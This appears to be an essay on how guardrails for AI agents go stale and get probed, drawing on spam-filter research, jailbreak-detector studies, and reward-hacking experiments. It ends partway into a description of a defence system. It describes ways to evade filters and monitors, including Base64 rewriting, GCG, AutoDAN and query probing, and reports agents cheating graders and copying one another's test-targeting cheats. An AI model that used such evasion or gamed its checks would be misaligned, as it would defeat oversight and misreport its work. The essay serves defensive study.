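Researchers usually test a filter on a fixed collection of examples. Fawcett argues in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that this leaves out most of what makes live spam difficult. In the research collections of the time, spam made up from 16.6% to 88.2% of the messages. In a single mailbox that one user tracked for a month, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%. Fawcett calculates that if losing a real email is ten times as bad as receiving a spam, swings of that size cover nearly half of all the conditions under which one might compare two filters. Which filter performs better could therefore change from one week to the next.

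The content changed unevenly as well. Fawcett counted words in one archive of spam for each week of 2002. Words such as "free" and "click" came and went all year, while "Nigeria" and "assistance" surged in week 18 with a wave of bank-transfer scams, and "christmas" surged in December. In April 2003, spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men, and a few months later the campaign's words had almost no predictive value. Spam mixed permanent, seasonal and one-off campaigns, and spammers also kept changing their wording to evade the filters.

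Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, tried to measure the decay directly with spam text messages. They trained the same type of language-model classifier on data ending in different years, then tested each version on spam that people reported on Twitter and Weibo. The table gives the percentage of spam caught in the first quarter of each year.

| Training data up to | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
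|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 60.3 | 82.6 | 71.0 | 78.1 |
| 2015 | 72.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 70.3 |
| 2018 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.3 |

The 2012 version caught 99% of spam from its own period, so it lost between 16 and 39 points. Age is probably not the main cause, although Li and colleagues attribute the drop to it. The 2012 data were all in English and contained only 747 spam messages, while the later spam came from different sources and was in dozens of languages. The 2015 version had newer data but did worse in every quarter. The 2018 version, the first to include spam from Twitter and Weibo, lost less than one point between 2019 and 2023.

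Even that stability may be misleading. All the messages that Li and colleagues took from Twitter and Weibo were spam, so a classifier could score well by learning to recognise the source. When they added ordinary tweets to a test set, a related model trained on the full collection wrongly flagged 71% of the legitimate messages in it. The figures are good evidence that a filter trained on one narrow source fails when the traffic changes, as a rule written for one set of tools would, but they don't show how quickly filters go stale.

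### A detector that retrains on its own labels

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, come closer to measuring the effect of age itself. They studied universal jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a chat model to answer almost any harmful question attached to them. Their collection contains about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023.

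The harmless prompts are real requests to a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and Piet and colleagues checked these by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 using only 76 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks. They used 188 archived copies of the site to track how the votes changed. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and attached a different harmful question to each.

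A detector trained once, on correctly labeled data from the first month, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A second version classified each week's prompts, added them to its training data with its own verdicts treated as correct labels, and retrained. A third version retrained each week on the true labels, which in practice would require people to label every prompt.

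| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, all months after the first | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.7% | not given |

A detector can learn from its own labels when new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for it to recognise them. Each variant it labels correctly becomes a training example, and the detector can then recognise variants that differ slightly more from the old jailbreaks. Jailbreaks have to change slowly enough for the detector to keep recognising the new variants.

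Piet and colleagues found several conditions under which self-training worked poorly. When the first training set covered one week instead of a month, the self-trained detector could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a looser 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.5% with retraining every two months, which was no better than never retraining. With true labels, the detector caught at least 99.6% throughout. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save money, also left it slightly worse than a detector that was never retrained.

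Self-training fails badly on attacks unlike any seen before. Piet and colleagues tested a self-trained detector against AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that search for text that defeats a model's safety training. The detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that drew a harmful answer. In live use it would have labelled the rest harmless and then trained on those labels, reinforcing the error each week.

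They therefore built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does and ignores how it looks:

1. It considers only prompts that drew a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question.
3. The monitor attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a chat model.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak.

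Swapping the questions helps distinguish a real jailbreak from a case where the model happened to answer one bad question. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks, fewer than the self-trained detector. But it caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts without being trained on either. Its false positive rate is ten times the detector's 0.1% setting, so it is better suited to finding cases for a person to examine than to blocking prompts or writing labels. An analyst who confirms a new kind of jailbreak can add it to the detector's training data.

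These results are encouraging, but an agent's operator should expect weaker ones. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. They cover single chat messages, while the harm an agent does may be spread over many tool calls. They also assume that P(y | x) is fixed, meaning that a prompt's correct label never changes. If the company opens a folder to contractors, a self-trained guardrail has no way to learn this. It would keep applying the old meaning of harmful, and nothing in its own labels would contradict it.

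### Reports and judges

A change in what counts as harmful has to come from people or from a judge informed of what they want. Both often make more mistakes than the filter they are supposed to correct.

*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites studies in which people asked to sort email got 3% to 7% of it wrong, while the best filters got about 0.5% wrong. In one of the paper's own datasets, two volunteer labels for the same message disagreed about 10% of the time. Such labels can hide a filter's decline. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to have an error rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how many of its mistakes coincide with the labellers'. For a filter with a true error rate of 1%, the range is 5% to 7%. These ranges overlap, so a guardrail's error rate could double without the operator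 being able to tell.

Some of these disagreements reflect different preferences rather than mistakes. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examines messages, such as certain newsletters, that some people want and others consider spam. Even an ideal filter does poorly on them unless it accounts for each user's preferences. The same problem arises with agents when one team allows its files on a shared drive and another forbids it. The guardrail then needs more information about the team, because more votes on the same action won't resolve the disagreement.

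Jailbreak datasets also contain labeling errors. Of 2,674 forum prompts that an earlier project had marked as jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues could use only about 900. Most of the rest were role-play stories written for a single purpose, and some were harmful questions with no jailbreak or were harmless. They also found 54 jailbreaks in chatbot logs that were supposed to be harmless. With those labels uncorrected, a perfect detector would have flagged all 54 and appeared to have a false positive rate of 0.27%, well above the 0.1% they wanted to measure.

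Mistaken labels do more damage when a system turns them into general rules. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent guardrail that learns from user reports and randomly reversed some of the reports. They compared their system, LiSA, with one that turns each report into general advice and one that stores each corrected case separately. They scored each system by F1, where 1 is perfect.

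| System | No false reports | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stores separate cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Writes general advice | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General advice was more useful than separate cases when every report was right, but slightly less useful when a fifth of the reports were wrong. A mistaken correction to one case affects only similar cases, but a mistaken general rule affects every action it covers.

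LiSA also writes general rules, but it holds them back until they have enough support. Like VEPA, it scores each rule by the cases for and against it. VEPA uses the median of the resulting distribution, while LiSA uses a more cautious value from the low end. At the 5th percentile, for example, a rule with one case in its favour and none against would score 0.22, and a rule with twenty would score 0.87, although both have been right every time. When Kim and colleagues removed this check, LiSA's own score with 20% false reports fell to 0.854.

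Real reports are likely to be worse than the simulated ones. Cormack and Kołcz describe earlier experiments in which people's natural mistakes harmed spam filters more than random mistakes did, presumably because people tend to misjudge the same confusing messages. Deliberate false reports would be worse still. The simulation also sent LiSA a report for every mistake the guardrail made, including harmful actions it had let through. In a real company, many of those actions would go unnoticed.

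Waiting for more evidence can also allow further harm. *SafeCoEvo* (2026), a system in which a model revises an agent's safety instructions, forbids changes to its policy for interpreting guard verdicts when the only evidence is a single false positive or false negative. This protects it against a confused user, but a system that treats single reports as noise will also ignore the first report of a new kind of leak until a second leak occurs. It is probably better to vary the delay with the harm. A person can investigate one report of leaked credentials the same day, while complaints about a blocked scratch file can accumulate.

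### Detecting unusual inputs

An operator who can't rely on reports can catch some changes by looking for actions that differ from past ones. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard model blocked 72% of harmful prompts in plain English but only 12% after a tester rewrote them in Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random characters. Even a crude check would flag the rewritten prompts, because ordinary users rarely write in Base64.

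However, such a detector monitors only the distribution of inputs, P(x). When the company opens the folder to contractors, agents run the same commands as before, so the detector misses the change. When the company installs a new tool, the detector flags the unfamiliar actions, almost all of which are harmless, and somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

The guard model's own confidence is an alternative signal, but it can be least reliable when the operator needs a warning. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, cites earlier work in which guard models' confidence scores became less accurate under jailbreak attacks. A model might be expected to become less sure as its inputs become less familiar, and Piet and colleagues did find that their fixed detector's confidence in its hardest jailbreaks declined slowly over the year. However, they needed the true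 labels to know which prompts were jailbreaks.

Changes that the operator makes are easier to catch. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions of a system on the same requests and measuring how often the outcome differs:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here *gₜ(x)* is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as answer it, refuse it or pass it to a person. If a new model version changes the outcome on 12 of 1,000 stored requests, then D is 1.2%, and somebody can read those 12 before release to judge whether the changes are improvements, which D doesn't measure. D also misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. It doesn't detect changes in the world between releases either, so *RADE* recommends testing on a fresh set of requests as well as the permanent one.

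### The evidence that a rule destroys

Most theory about drift assumes that the correct label eventually becomes known. In Žliobaitė's framework, the system makes a prediction, receives the correct label, and adds it to its history. A forecast of tomorrow's sales fits this framework, but a guardrail doesn't, because once it blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have done harm.

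An operator can therefore count how many actions a rule blocks but not how many of those blocks were correct. After the company moves its passwords to a vault, the old credentials rule may go on blocking twenty file copies a day, even though the files no longer contain anything secret. On a dashboard, this looks like twenty leaks prevented. Fawcett saw the same danger in filters that permanently delete suspected spam, because deleting a legitimate message also deletes the evidence that the filter was wrong.

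The missing evidence also biases what the system learns next. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) considers spam filters whose users never open the spam folder. Users correct the filter when spam reaches the inbox, but not when real mail goes to the spam folder. This can severely impair a simple learner that adjusts only after a mistake, because every correction pushes it towards blocking more.

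Users' silence doesn't necessarily mean that they approve of a filter. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describing Google's spam filtering, treat users' rare visits to the spam folder as a sign that it contains few real messages. They may well have been right about Gmail, but users who had stopped looking for mistakes would also visit it rarely. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to its security website, in which 52% regularly checked their spam folder and 12% never did. These visitors were probably more careful than most people.

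Mistaken blocks are even less likely to be reported when an agent is doing the work. If the agent finds another way to do the task after a mistaken block, as it usually does in Claude Code's auto mode, the user may never learn that the block occurred.

### Recovering the evidence

The easiest remedy is to have a person examine a random sample of blocked actions. This works well when the log shows whether the action was harmful, as with a password that is obviously a dummy, but less well when the harm depends on something the log doesn't record, such as who could read the folder that day.

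An operator can instead **replay the action in a sandbox**. For the credentials rule, the operator would restore a copy of the project as it was at the time, replace the passwords with decoys, run the blocked command, and check whether an outsider could read the result. This requires the harness to save the state of the files and permissions along with the command. Piet and colleagues' monitor similarly reruns suspected chat jailbreaks and inspects the answers, but some jailbreaks were so long that they filled the test model's context window. The model produced little or no output, and the monitor counted the prompts as harmless. A sandbox without the company's real cloud drive could likewise clear a dangerous upload because the upload failed during the replay. No sandbox can determine whether the user was entitled to share the file.

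**Logging without blocking** produces better evidence at greater risk. The rule records what it would have stopped but lets the action proceed. This suits new rules that nobody trusts yet and old rules that may no longer be needed. *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent, applies the idea to email by asking selected users to vote on some of their incoming messages. The system delivers these messages even if the filter has marked them as spam, so users vote on messages the filter would have blocked as well as those it would have let through.

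An operator can limit the risk by releasing only a small random share of blocked actions. If the share is *ε*, then

estimated wrong blocks = harmless actions among those released / ε

The rule in the million-action example makes 1,090 blocks a day, of which 90 are right. If the operator releases 1% of the blocked actions, about 11 get through each day. About 10 of these will be harmless, from which the operator can correctly estimate around 1,000 wrong blocks a day. About one will be harmful, which may be acceptable for a rule against overwriting scratch files but is unacceptable for a rule against leaking credentials. For severe harms, the operator has to rely on replays and human review instead, so the most important rules are also the hardest to check.

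### Why old rules can't simply be dropped

A rule that hasn't blocked anything for a year may still be preventing attacks. Perhaps nobody attempts the attack any more, or perhaps attackers know that it fails and would try it again as soon as the rule was deleted. The log looks the same in both cases, so an operator who deletes all such rules because stale ones are hard to detect may remove some that are still needed.

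Old attacks can return. Fawcett reports that the Nigerian bank scam spam declined quickly after the police arrested the people behind it, but others adopted the idea and variants kept circulating. Seasonal spam, such as Christmas spam, disappears for eleven months and then comes back, so a filter that keeps only the last three months of data will have no examples of it when it returns. Žliobaitė notes that training only on recent examples suits a sudden and permanent change, but when conditions recur, it is better to select useful examples from the whole history.

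Keeping old examples seems to do little harm to a trained classifier. Li and colleagues' 2018 version still caught 98% of the 2012 spam and nearly all of the later spam. Piet and colleagues retrained on everything since the first month, but they warn that the data, and so the resources needed for training, grow for as long as the system runs. A list of written rules also grows, and each rule can block legitimate work.

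Once the passwords are in the vault, the operator can set the credentials rule to log matches without blocking them, instead of deleting it, and keep the original incident in the regression set. If a contractor later starts a project from an old template with passwords in its settings file, the log will show the rule matching again, but the first copy of the file will already be public. An operator who thinks this is at all likely should keep the rule blocking and accept that it will block a few copies of harmless files.

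## How attackers find the limits of a rule

An attacker who wants the credentials file can probe the rule against copying it without waiting for the rule to become outdated. Researchers who studied spam treated probing as a search problem whose difficulty depends on how much the attacker loses with each change and how many attempts the attacker can make.

### The cheapest message that gets through

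Many spam filters work like SpamAssassin, adding up a weight for each feature of a message and blocking the message if the total exceeds a threshold *T*:

blocked if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the message contains feature *i*, such as a particular word, and 0 if it doesn't. Words typical of spam have positive weights, and words typical of ordinary mail have negative ones.

Suppose *T* is 5.0 and an advertisement scores 6.4: 3.0 for "pills", 1.9 for "cheap" and 1.5 for "click here". The spammer has to lower the score by at least 1.4, but each change makes the advertisement less persuasive, which reduces sales.

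| Change | Fall in score | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "pills" | 3.0 | $800 |
| Remove "click here" | 1.5 | $500 |
| Replace "cheap" with "low-priced" | 1.0 | $200 |
| Add "meeting" | 0.6 | $100 |
| Add "Thursday" | 0.3 | $100 |

Replacing "cheap" and adding "meeting" lowers the score to 4.8 at a cost of $300, and no cheaper combination gets past the filter. If delivery is worth $400, the spammer makes the changes. If the operator then sets the weight of "meeting" to zero, the cheapest way through is to remove "click here" for $500. The filter would still let that version through, but it costs more than delivery is worth, so the spammer is better off giving up.

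*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. *W(x, x′)* is the spammer's cost of turning message *x* into *x′*, and *ΔU* is the spammer's gain from delivery. The spammer finds the lowest-cost *x′* that the filter passes, which the paper calls the minimum cost camouflage, and sends it if W(x, x′) < ΔU. In the filter's payoffs, losing a real email is at least ten times as bad as letting a spam through.

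One experiment used 2,412 real emails and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam delivered and lost one for each word changed, so it could change up to 20 words without a net loss. The experiment tested two filters against this spammer: an ordinary statistical filter and one designed to account for the changes. For each incoming message, the second filter calculated which spams the spammer would have disguised as that message and counted their probability as evidence of spam.

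| Spammer's tactic | Spams missed by ordinary filter | Spams missed by anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not given |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely. The anticipating filter recovered almost all of the loss and blocked at most one real email. But the test favoured it, because Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs, that the spammer knew the filter's weights, and that the spammer didn't expect the filter to anticipate the attack. A real spammer might choose a tactic that the filter had not modelled.

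When both sides kept adapting, the simulated contest between spammer and filter never settled. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, the filter began to treat them as signs of spam, and the spammer dropped them. The filter then went back to treating the words as innocent, and the spammer used them again. The filter's performance swung between two levels for as long as the simulation ran. An operator who retires a rule because an attack has stopped could start the same cycle.

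### How many attempts an attacker needs

A real attacker rarely knows the weights and has to learn by trying. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many attempts that takes. In their model, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Each attempt, called a membership query, reveals only whether the filter blocks a given message. Let *a(x)* be the cost of sending *x* in place of the message the attacker would ideally send. The minimal adversarial cost is

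MAC = the lowest a(x) among all messages x that the filter passes

A type of filter is *k-learnable* if the attacker can always find a passing message that costs at most *k* × MAC, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Doubling the features then multiplies the queries by a roughly fixed factor instead of squaring them.

Filters that add up weights are 2-learnable when each feature is either present or absent and every change counts equally. The attacker starts from the passing message and undoes its differences from the ideal one, either removing one difference at a time or exchanging two for one, and keeps each change that still passes. When no such change remains, the message differs from the ideal one by at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the filter, which matters because Lowd and Meek also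 proved that finding out whether a given word affects the result can be computationally intractable. Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the approach to filters with curved boundaries, provided that either the blocked or the passing messages form a region without dents or holes.

An attacker may still need to send a lot of email even if the number of messages grows only polynomially. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages and ran a streamlined version of the search 1,000 times for each filter and word list. One was a naive Bayes filter, which sets each word's weight by counting how often it occurs in spam and in real mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from real mail.

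| Filter | Words the attacker could try | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

These figures leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point. In the other runs, the result never cost more than 1.5 times the minimum.

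The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade than the other filter, although it missed 31% less spam at the same false positive rate. It gave a few words very large weights, so a few changes had a large effect. A guardrail can therefore score better on stored attacks while becoming easier to evade.

An attacker who is willing to change a message more than necessary needs less effort. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for innocent words that a spammer could add to any spam. A spammer who guessed at these words without any feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters tested by adding 150 words or fewer. If the spammer could test messages against the filter first, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because spammers had used them so often that the filters associated them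 with spam.

### Why simple rules are quick to map

Attackers can work out a readable rule much more easily than a weighted score. The rule "if a command copies a credentials file to a public folder, block it" is a conjunction, meaning that it applies only when all of its conditions hold. Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can learn a conjunction exactly with one query per feature. The attacker starts from a blocked request and changes one feature at a time. If the request now passes, that feature was one of the conditions.

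Keeping the rule secret therefore gives little protection. It matters more whether the attacker can avoid meeting one of its conditions and still carry out the attack. A rule against copying `settings` to `public` depends on two folder names, so an attacker can easily evade it by using a different name. If the rule instead forbids putting working passwords where outsiders can read them, the attacker can't avoid its conditions without giving up the attack. The attack can then succeed only if the checker misjudges the case, for example by failing to recognise a password.

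In theory, there is also a kind of filter that attackers can't beat efficiently by probing. If a filter passes only two particular messages, an attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying a vast number of combinations. But a guardrail this strict would also stop most legitimate work, unless the job is very narrow.

Lowd and Meek's model applies less well to rules written in prose. A language model that applies such rules has no fixed list of features for the attacker to test, and it may give different answers to the same request. Lowd and Meek assumed consistent answers and a filter that didn't change during the search. They left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help an attacker against later versions, although frequent retraining made the added-word attacks less effective in their preliminary tests.

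### Drift that follows the filter

Attackers who search in this way also change the data that the filter receives. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) distinguishes this change from ordinary drift in three ways: only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on which filter the operator has deployed, and it matters only if it makes that filter worse. Two companies with different guardrails would therefore see different drift from the same attackers, and an operator can partly choose the direction of drift by choosing the filter.

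One argument against putting every useful signal into the filter is that attackers can learn to imitate whatever it checks. Suppose legitimate requests have two traits, A and B, and malicious ones have neither. If the filter checks both, a patient attacker learns to imitate both, and the attacks become indistinguishable from legitimate requests. If the filter checks only A, the attacker learns to imitate A and gets through, but probing cannot reveal that B matters. The operator can then notice a surge of requests that have A without B.

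One system divides the features between two models, one that decides what to block and one that makes no decisions outsiders can observe. When disagreement between the two rises, suggesting an attack, people label some recent examples and the system retrains. In a simulated attack on a phishing-website detector, this system averaged 90% to 91% accuracy, with people labelling 2.5% to 4.2% of the examples. A filter that never changed averaged 69%, and retraining with a label for every example reached 94%.

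Sethi and Kantardzic also tested a drift detector that looked for a rise in uncertain cases. It raised no alarm in any of their four single-attack tests, because the simulated attackers discarded attempts that looked borderline. This is another reason not to rely on a guard model's confidence as a warning.

Half of the inputs in Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations were malicious, so disagreement rose sharply once the attack began. If only 100 in a million actions were harmful, ordinary disagreements could hide the rise. The visible filter also uses less information, which they accept may make evasion slightly easier. For agents, the closest equivalent is a rule that alerts a person without blocking anything. Attackers can't discover it by probing, but the alert may arrive after credentials have leaked.

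### Making each attempt cost more

Companies that fight abuse usually can't stop people from probing, so they try to make it slow and expensive. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe a system that made 25 billion checks a day on users' actions. They divide the contest into four phases:

1. **Attack.** The attack is under way and nobody has noticed.
2. **Detect.** The defender has noticed and is preparing a response.
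3. **Defence.** The response works, and the attacker hasn't realised it yet.
4. **Mutate.** The attacker has realised it and is looking for a way around.

The attacker benefits from the first two phases and the defender from the last two. So the defender tries to detect and respond quickly, then keep the attacker unaware or busy for as long as possible.

In one case, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts. When Facebook filtered the text, the phishers added punctuation, web code and images. Facebook then used the senders' internet addresses and users' spam reports, which forced the phishers to route their messages through networks of hijacked computers. Internet addresses worked well because they are harder to change than words. Spam filters that matched known images were easier to evade, because spammers made small random changes to each picture. Bhowmick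 and Hazarika report that one database held more than 40 million spam signatures by mid-2012.

**Hiding the response** prolongs the defence phase. Facebook let a suspected phishing account see its own messages while the intended victims saw nothing, so the attacker's tests appeared to succeed. This also deceives honest people whom the system wrongly suspects, and they can't appeal against a block they don't know about. With agents, a false report of success would do further damage, because the agent would continue as though its action had succeeded. An operator could instead refuse openly without naming the rule. This gives a prober less information, but it also withholds the explanation that helps an honest agent find a safe alternative and that a user needs to contest the decision.

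**Delaying the response** makes it harder for attackers to tell which attempt caused a verdict. If each verdict takes an hour, ten successive attempts take longer than a working day. But an agent can't usefully wait an hour for permission to run a command, and if the command runs in the meantime, the rule can't stop it. It is more practical to block the action at once and delay the penalty, such as suspending the account the next day. The drawback is that an honest user who appeals may no longer remember what they were doing.

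**Limiting attempts** works only if accounts are hard to get, because attackers open many accounts to get around per-account limits. If an attack takes 25,000 queries and each account allows 50, the attacker needs 500 accounts. Charging for them or checking identities makes accounts harder to get, but it also excludes people who can't pay or don't have the right documents. Facebook tried to delete fake accounts before attackers had gained enough from them to justify the effort of creating them. This puts the most suspicion on new users, who have the least history to support an appeal.

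A limit of 50 attempts does not protect a rule whose boundary an attacker can find in ten. A much lower limit would lock out honest users, whose agents trigger false positives during normal work. Puzzles meant to stop automated attempts can also fail. The Koobface malware showed Facebook's puzzles to the owners of infected computers and warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved them, and many owners did.

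Account limits are even weaker when the attacker has hijacked an honest user's agent. Stein and colleagues found that internet addresses did not help against malicious software, because it ran on the user's computer. An agent that follows planted instructions also acts from its owner's account, so suspending that account punishes the victim and does little to the attacker.

**Varying the checks** makes the results of earlier attempts less useful. However, randomness can help an attacker who is free to retry. If a harmful request has a 5% chance of passing each time, independently, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

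1 − 0.95ⁿ

The attacker's chance of getting through at least once exceeds 50% after 14 attempts. An operator who randomises therefore also needs to count failures, or make a refusal apply to later versions of the same request. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) summarises a theoretical result that the best policy tends to be either choosing among the available checks with equal probability, regardless of their accuracy, or not randomising at all. Equal probability means using the weaker checks as often as the better ones, which causes more false positives for honest users. Randomising may also give two users different answers to the same request, and someone reviewing an appeal may be unable to reproduce the block.

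Varying the rules between customers may be more useful. Anyone who buys the same agent product as the target can test attacks on their own copy without the target's operator seeing them. Graham thought that personal spam filters would resist added-word attacks because the most innocent words, such as the names of friends, differ between recipients. Company-specific rules could help agents in the same way, but each company's users would have to learn them and its administrators would have to maintain them.

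### Who probes an agent's guardrails

Outside attackers are the closest equivalent of spammers. Someone who plants instructions in a web page to steal credentials may not see the guardrail's verdict, but they can see whether the credentials arrive. How well guardrails withstand attackers who adapt is a separate question, and it can be answered by measurement.

Users also learn what a guardrail lets through, often without meaning harm. A developer tired of blocked uploads may find a wording that works and share it with colleagues. Facebook had a similar problem with what Stein and colleagues call "creepers", real users who annoyed others, for example by sending friend requests to many strangers. Explaining how to use the site properly did a lot to reduce unwanted requests. Explaining rules conflicts with the advice to hide the response, since users can't learn from a rule nobody explains.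 An operator could explain blocks to known employees and say less to anonymous customers, although an attacker using a stolen employee account would then see the explanations too.

The agent itself may be the most persistent at probing a rule, since it can retry within seconds, usually sees the error message, and has a task to finish. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agent's first trick failed on a technicality, but its second worked. The agent then noticed that the grader's filter banned only four commands and overlooked a feature that could make an unproved statement trivially true.

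The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. According to a DeepMind report quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes. One successful search was enough for the whole group, and a limit on each agent's attempts would not have stopped the agents that read the answer in the library.

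### Cheating that spreads after a rejection

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, having fixed the designs and analyses in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code that targeted the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In most of the experiments, agents could also read a record of what their teammates had submitted. These results come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

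| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat accepted, then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. When an automatic label marked a cheat as rejected, most agents still copied it. Agents cheated less after seeing a rejected cheat than after seeing an accepted one, but still far more than agents that had seen no cheat.

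Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that accepting a cheat works as permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The second is that a cheat demonstrates a method, which stays in the record even if the cheat is rejected. The second is more worrying for guardrails, because the next agent can learn how to attempt a blocked action from a detailed log of it. In the experiment where Vaid examined this, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a rule that matched the text of the first cheat would probably have missed the rest.

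Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more than rejection did, if they came early enough. When the record showed a cheat without a verdict, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the cheat was marked as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning. Cheating also carried over less when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. With a new agent, the figures were 39% and 32%.

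These rates may not carry over to other work. Every problem had a test that honest code could not pass, which makes cheating unusually tempting, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that used exploits from a shared message board, but cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

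Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. Even so, an operator has good reason to keep blocked attempts out of any memory that agents share, while storing them in full for the people or systems that write rules. This precaution has little downside if the agents still get a short warning about what is forbidden.

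## Whether updated rules hold against attackers who adapt

Published defences have mostly failed against serious attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past 12 of them, most more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Those defences stayed fixed while the attackers searched for ways past them. Two studies from autumn 2026 measure how much it helps to add a rule after each incident. One runs attack programs against a system that writes its own rules, and the other follows people who attacked each other in an online game.

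### How SED turns successful attacks into rules

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe a system called SED that works on an agent without retraining it. SED's rules, which it calls policies, are text that the agent reads before each task. The loop runs as follows:

1. SED compares the new request with every rule in its library and picks the three closest, with at most two from the same branch of the library. It adds the more general rule above each one and puts them all in the agent's instructions.
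2. The agent does the task.
3. A judge reads the whole trajectory and decides whether it was harmful. If it was, the judge records the harm, how the attack worked and the passage that proves it. The judge is the same model as the agent, in a separate call.
4. A further call turns the harmful trajectory into at most three rules. Each states when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.
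5. SED looks for existing rules with similar names. It merges a duplicate, groups related rules under a more general one, or starts a new branch.

In the credentials case, one incident might produce a rule about copying passwords to a public folder, and another might produce a rule about pasting them into a public chat. SED could group both under a broader rule about exposing passwords to outsiders. That broader rule might also catch passwords exposed through a share link, which neither specific rule mentions.

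SED learns only from attacks that work. It discards harmless trajectories and attacks the agent refused, so an attacker can fail 49 times without adding anything to the library.

### Results against two attack programs

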